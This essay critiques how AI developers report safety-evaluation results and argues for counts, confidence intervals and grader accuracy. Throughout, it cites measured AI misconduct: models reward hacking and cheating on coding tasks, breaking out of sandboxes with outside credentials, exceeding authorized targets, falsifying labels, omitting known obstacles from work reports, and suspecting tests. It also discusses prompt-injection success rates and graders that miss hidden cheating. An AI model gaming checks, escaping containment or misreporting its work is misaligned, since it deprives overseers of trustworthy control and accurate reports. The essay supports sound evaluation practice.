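| Counts | Flagged runs and total runs | The same for both models | Treating 2 flags in 20 runs like 200 in 2,000 |
| Scenarios | Number of scenarios and runs of each | Whether both models faced the same ones | Counting repeated runs as new evidence |
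| Interval | A range for the rate, with its method | A range for the difference or ratio, with its method | Mistaking chance for improvement |
| Grader accuracy | Sensitivity and specificity on a human-checked sample | Both figures for each model separately | Mistaking better-hidden misbehavior for less misbehavior |
| Choice of tasks | How the developer found or wrote them | Whether it used either model's past failures | Penalizing the old model for its known weak spots |
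| Averaging | How the developer combined several rates | The same method for both models | Hiding a regression behind an average |
| Changes | Corrections to this rate | Changes to tasks, settings or grader since the last report | Comparing results from two different tests |

### What goes wrong without them

In early testing, Anthropic's safety filters blocked about 55% fewer requests with Claude Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If these were the only kinds of block, about three quarters of the blocks with Fable 5.1 must have concerned cybersecurity. But these figures don't show whether the filters blocked one in ten requests with Fable 5.1 or one in ten thousand.

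The same article gives both rates for a test of finding known security flaws. Claude Opus 5.5 found 81.3% of them and Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, which the article describes as a 10.2% relative increase. These results could also be reported as a more impressive 44% reduction in the share of flaws missed, from 18.7% to 10.4%. Readers who have both rates can calculate either figure.

The number of runs per scenario can change the meaning of a rate. OpenAI published results from Gray Swan on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks and estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of single attempts that worked against Astra could be from about 0.6%, if each successful attack worked only once, to 8.5%,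 if each worked every time. OpenAI stated the number of attempts, but someone who saw only "8.5%" could misjudge the rate per attempt by up to a factor of 15.

A report that compares two models should give a margin of error for the difference between their rates, as well as for each rate. Anthropic reported that, on harmless requests about sensitive subjects, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.02%, plus or minus 0.04 points, and Sonnet 4 refused 0.15%, plus or minus 0.10. It described the differences as within the margin of error, perhaps because the two ranges overlap slightly. But if these are independent 95% margins, the difference is 0.13 points with a margin of about 0.11, so its interval excludes zero.

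Readers also need to know how the developer calculated the interval. Sonnet 4.5's interval extends below zero, but a refusal rate can't be negative. In extended thinking mode, its rate was 0.00%, plus or minus 0.00. The textbook formula gives the same zero-width interval whenever a test finds no refusals, even though the true rate may be above zero. With rates this low, a careful analyst would recalculate the intervals by a better method before deciding whether the two models differ.

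A better grader can change a score even when the model stays the same. In March 2026, Anthropic applied an improved cheating detector to Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. The new detector flagged nine unintended solutions that the old one had missed. Anthropic marked those answers wrong, which lowered the score from 74.72% to 74.01%. Of the single-agent setups, it rechecked only the one with the best score, so the scores of the others may still include missed cheating.

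Anthropic also changed its set of hack-prone coding problems for the Sonnet 4.5 card. The original set had problems on which Sonnet 3.7 often cheated, and Anthropic added others on which Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 had cheated. It doesn't mention adding any because Sonnet 4.5 cheated on them, so the selection probably favors the new model. Readers can allow for this only because Anthropic explained how it picked the problems.

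Rates are also easier to interpret when a report states how its test tasks relate to training. Anthropic drew its hack-prone problems from the same distribution of tasks that it uses in training. After Astra had finished training, OpenAI wrote two of its tests of whether models respect restrictions, so Astra could not have practiced on them.

The choice of average can change the reported reduction. Across the card's five measures, hacking rates average 15.4% for Sonnet 4.5 and 26.0% for Sonnet 4, a reduction of 41%. Averaging the five relative reductions instead gives 62%, because the rate fell from 14% to 1% on one measure and by only a quarter on another. Anthropic wrote that Sonnet 4.5 was a "roughly 2× improvement" over Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. The ratio of average rates matches that description for the two Opus models, but is only 1.7 for Sonnet 4.

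Changes to a test can affect comparisons as well as individual rates. The tests in the Sonnet 4.5 card were generally better at provoking hacking than earlier versions, so Anthropic advised readers to concentrate on the comparisons between models, which it said had not changed. The average rates stayed in the same order, but some of the differences between models changed a lot. Measured by hidden tests, Opus 4's rate was 43% below Sonnet 3.7's in the Claude 4 card and 85% below it in the Sonnet 4.5 card. On impossible tasks without the anti-hack prompt, Opus 4's rate had been 35% lower than Sonnet 3.7's on the corrected figures, but in the Sonnet 4.5 card both models hacked 85% of the time.

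Settings can also affect the rate. OpenAI's launch post for Astra gives Sol's rate of going beyond its authorized target as 48%, but the system card gives 55.4% at maximum reasoning effort on what appears to be the same test.

### The "65%" claim in full

The version below applies the list to Anthropic's claim about the two Claude 4 models. It uses the average of all six measures in the system card, with the September 2025 corrections. The averages and reductions are calculated from the card's rounded rates.

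Claude Opus 4 had an average reward hacking rate of 18.2% and Claude Sonnet 4 had one of 14.8%, compared with 47.2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7. These are reductions of 29.0 percentage points (61.5%) and 32.3 points (68.6%). Anthropic corrected four of the new models' rates after the launch, and the original figures gave reductions of 67.8% and 69.6%. To interpret the reductions, readers also need their 95% intervals and the method used to calculate them, the numbers of flagged and total runs for each model, the number of scenarios, and the number of runs of each scenario. Anthropic published none of these. It detected hacks with automatic classifiers and hidden tests, but didn't publish their sensitivity or specificity for each model. Each average weights six measures equally, although two use the same hack-prone coding problems and two use the same impossible tasks. Anthropic picked the hack-prone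 problems because Sonnet 3.7 had sometimes cheated on them, wrote the impossible tasks to have no honest solution, and took two more sets of tasks from environments used in training, so the rates don't show how often the models hack in ordinary use.

Anthropic could probably have reported the counts and the number of scenarios at launch, since it needed most of them to calculate the rates. The intervals would have taken some analysis, particularly because measures that share tasks are not independent. Only measuring the grader's accuracy would have required much new work.

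Nobody would put all of this in a launch post, but the post could have given the two rates: "On six measures of cheating at coding tasks, Claude Opus 4's average rate was 18%, down from 47% for Claude Sonnet 3.7." This sentence takes no more space than the original claim, and the post could have linked to the full version in the system card.

Anthropic could also have led with a single measure, such as the hacking rate on impossible tasks without the anti-hack prompt. On the corrected figures, that rate fell from 78% to 51% for both new models. The reduction would look smaller, but readers would know what kind of task it described, and one interval would be enough.

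### What developers publish now

The table compares three recent results. The first is the set of reward hacking rates in Anthropic's September 2025 Sonnet 4.5 card. The second is OpenAI's September 2026 comparison of Astra and Sol on past Codex tasks. The third comes from Anthropic's November 2026 release of Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic tested in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an enclosure meant to keep an agent away from other systems). Help Net Security reported how often each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

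The first two columns show what the developer reported in the text and tables alongside the result. The third shows what the news article included, and Anthropic's own documents may contain more.

| Item | Sonnet 4.5: reward hacking | GPT-6 Astra: Codex tasks | Mythos 5.2: sandbox test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both absolute rates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flagged and total counts | No | Yes | Approximate total only |
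| Scenarios and runs of each | No | Yes, one run per model | Approximate number of scenarios only |
| Interval and method | No | No | No |
| Grader's accuracy for each model | No | No | No |
| How tasks were chosen | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| How results were averaged | Partly | Not needed | Not needed |
| Changes since the last report | Yes | Yes | No |

None of the three accounts gives an interval or the grader's accuracy. Together they suggest that developers find it easier to describe their tests than to report the uncertainty of the results. But they come from only two developers, so they don't show how others, such as Google, report results.

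OpenAI comes closest to reporting everything on the list. It gives both counts (34 and 73 flags), the number of tasks, the rule for choosing them and the definition of a serious flag. It also reports that the number of misbehavior categories increased from 6 to 11. Readers can calculate the missing interval from the two flag counts. If the flags are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 53% reduction is 30% to 69%. Results for each task could narrow this interval because both models faced the same tasks, though similarities among tasks from the same employees could widen it.

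Publishing both rates lets readers check a claimed reduction. In a caption in the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic described the model as half as likely as its predecessors to hack impossible tasks when it had no instruction against hacking. But the table above the caption gives rates of 53% for Sonnet 4.5 and 70% to 85% for the older models, which is a reduction of 24% to 38%. Nobody outside Anthropic could have noticed the mistake from the caption alone.

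Both developers already report more detail for other tests. Anthropic gave margins of error for Sonnet 4.5's replies to harmful requests and used them to identify statistically significant improvements. OpenAI reported 95% intervals for results on its fixed set of jailbreak prompts and said that half of the prompts came from an attacker program it had not used to generate training data.

It also published counts from outside testers. The UK AI Security Institute found 60 attacks in 499 runs, and 2 in 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access. The Wilson interval for the second rate is 0.1% to 1.4%, assuming independent runs. In Apollo's test, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 further runs where the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would cause.

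When developers mention chance, they sometimes do so to excuse a worse result. OpenAI wrote that Astra's performance on requests combining text and images generally improved, and that its one regression, on hateful content, was not statistically significant. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5.5 described slightly lower scores on election integrity as within the margin of error. Both statements may be correct, but readers can't judge the improvements fairly unless the developer applies the same test to them. Anthropic did this in the Sonnet 4.5 card when it described the lower refusal rate as within the margin of error, though the printed margins suggest this description was too cautious.

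Many comparisons contain no numbers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) reports that the model had an "overall lower rate of undesirable behaviors" than Sonnet 4.6. The overview of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes the new models as similar to Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to omit known obstacles when they report their work. A verbal summary is reasonable in an overview, but the developer should give the counts and an interval in the detailed results, because "similar" can mean either that a large test found almost no difference or that a small test could not have detected a difference.

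### Existing reporting rules

Medicine has had a comparable standard for decades in CONSORT, a guideline for reporting randomized trials. For outcomes with only two possible values, such as survival or death, it recommends reporting both absolute and relative effects. It also calls for the results in each group and the precision of the estimated effect, such as a 95% confidence interval. These recommendations cover the first, second and fourth items on the list.

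An extension of CONSORT covers trials that assign whole groups, such as all the patients of a clinic, to the same treatment. It recommends reporting how strongly results within a group are correlated. AI developers could adopt this rule almost unchanged, because runs of one scenario resemble each other in somewhat the same way as patients at one clinic.

Many medical journals require authors to follow CONSORT, although it is not a law. No journal editor can impose a similar requirement on a company that publishes a system card on its own website.

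In machine learning, the closest equivalent is the checklist that authors must submit with papers for NeurIPS, a major research conference. On it, they state whether they report error bars or other suitable information about statistical significance. Under the instructions, they should explain what variation the error bars cover and how they calculated them, and should avoid symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values, such as the negative refusal rates at the low end of Sonnet 4.5's range.

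Authors must complete the checklist, but they may answer "no" and explain why. The checklist applies only to papers submitted to the conference, so a company can publish a system card without error bars even if its researchers have to address them in a paper about a test.

Following NIST's 2026 publications on AI evaluation is voluntary. The statistical models that Keller and colleagues recommend would help with intervals and repeated runs. But their report and NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks deal mainly with test scores and how to analyze them, so they are less useful for deciding whether a model behaves similarly in tests and in ordinary use.

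The European Union's rules have more legal force. The AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU, including a duty to evaluate them. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes one way to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign are still subject to the Act.

Signatories to the Code agree to prepare a Safety and Security Model Report for each model that could pose what the Act calls systemic risk. They describe the model, explain why they consider its risks acceptable and document their evaluations. The Code also calls for scientific rigor, including reproducible results. The full report goes to the EU's AI Office, but the public may get only a summary. Regulators could therefore receive counts and intervals that readers of the system card don't see.

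None of these rules requires a developer to put a baseline next to "65% less likely" in a launch post. CONSORT's wording comes closest to what readers need, but it applies to medical trials. The EU can demand information from AI companies, but its Code doesn't specify which statistics public claims should include.

### Objections to publishing more

Developers can publish run counts without revealing much about confidential methods. A competitor learns almost nothing about OpenAI's monitor from the number of flags it raised. A developer could also publish results for each scenario under labels such as "scenario 12", without the prompts, and readers could then calculate clustered and paired intervals.

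Information about the grader can be more sensitive. If a developer also uses the grader to catch misuse of its products, a list of what the grader misses would help people evade it. The developer could then publish the grader's overall sensitivity and specificity for each model and show the breakdown by type of misbehavior only to an outside auditor. It could also give the auditor the prompts, full transcripts and grader's instructions.

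Some auditors now have that kind of access. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. A statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says assessors can receive source code, training and evaluation data, and access to monitoring systems, depending on the work. An assessor with this access could recount the flags, check how staff chose the tasks and relabel a random sample of runs.

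But OpenAI chose the assessors, and the public still depends on what they are allowed to publish. OpenAI's plan includes protocols for publication, disputes and conflicts of interest. OpenAI also presents the assessments as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary. Giving auditors access is therefore a good way to protect sensitive details, but it doesn't justify withholding the basic counts from the public.

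A developer can report everything on the list without publishing its tasks. It has a good reason to keep them secret, since future models that train on published tasks could learn the right behavior for those tasks without improving elsewhere. The developer can state how many tasks there were, who wrote them and whether it selected them from earlier failures. An auditor can compare that description with the actual tasks.

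Keeping a test secret doesn't keep its tasks, or similar ones, out of the developer's own training, so a report should state whether the new model could have practiced on them. Developers can also release a few tasks they no longer use, so that outsiders can see what the test was like.

The list doesn't set a minimum number of runs, so a developer can follow it without delaying a release for a larger test. A company that made 40 runs can report that number and a wide interval on the same day, though the wide interval may make the result less impressive.

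Checking the grader takes longer. If reading one record takes ten minutes, reading 500 from each of two models would take about 167 hours, or roughly a week for four people. A developer could publish the other items at launch, mark the grader's accuracy as not yet measured and add it later. Developers already update their cards after publication. Anthropic corrected Sonnet 4.6's BrowseComp scores after 17 days, and OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a health test after 19. Either company could also give the records to an auditor and publish the result when it was ready.

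The last objection is that an interval can make a poor test look scientific. In Anthropic's sandbox test, Mythos 5.2 broke out in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios. If the scenarios are independent, the margin of error is about 0.8 percentage points. But Help Net Security reported that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 were more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behavior in real settings harder to predict. The interval doesn't include that uncertainty, so a reader could easily mistake 0.8 points for the total possible error.

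Even if the test has other weaknesses, readers need the interval to tell which differences could be due to chance. Mythos 5.2's rate is slightly lower than Opus 5.5's 3.3% on the same test, but the gap is about four scenarios in 1,800. Chance could easily produce that gap, so it is weak evidence that Mythos 5.2 is safer. Mythos 5.1's rate of 21% is much too high for chance to explain its difference from Mythos 5.2's.

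A developer can deal with both problems by stating next to the interval what it covers and what it leaves out, for example, "This range reflects chance in the choice of scenarios. It doesn't include labeling errors or differences between the test and ordinary use." OpenAI added a similar warning to Astra's score of zero on its hacking test, noting that the result "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary".

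Judging whether a test is good requires seeing its tasks. An auditor can read a sample of them, look for clues that a model could use to detect the test, and suggest situations that the developer overlooked. Transluce has a similar assignment at OpenAI. According to ITPro, it will examine the company's own alignment evaluations to find out what they miss and how to improve them.
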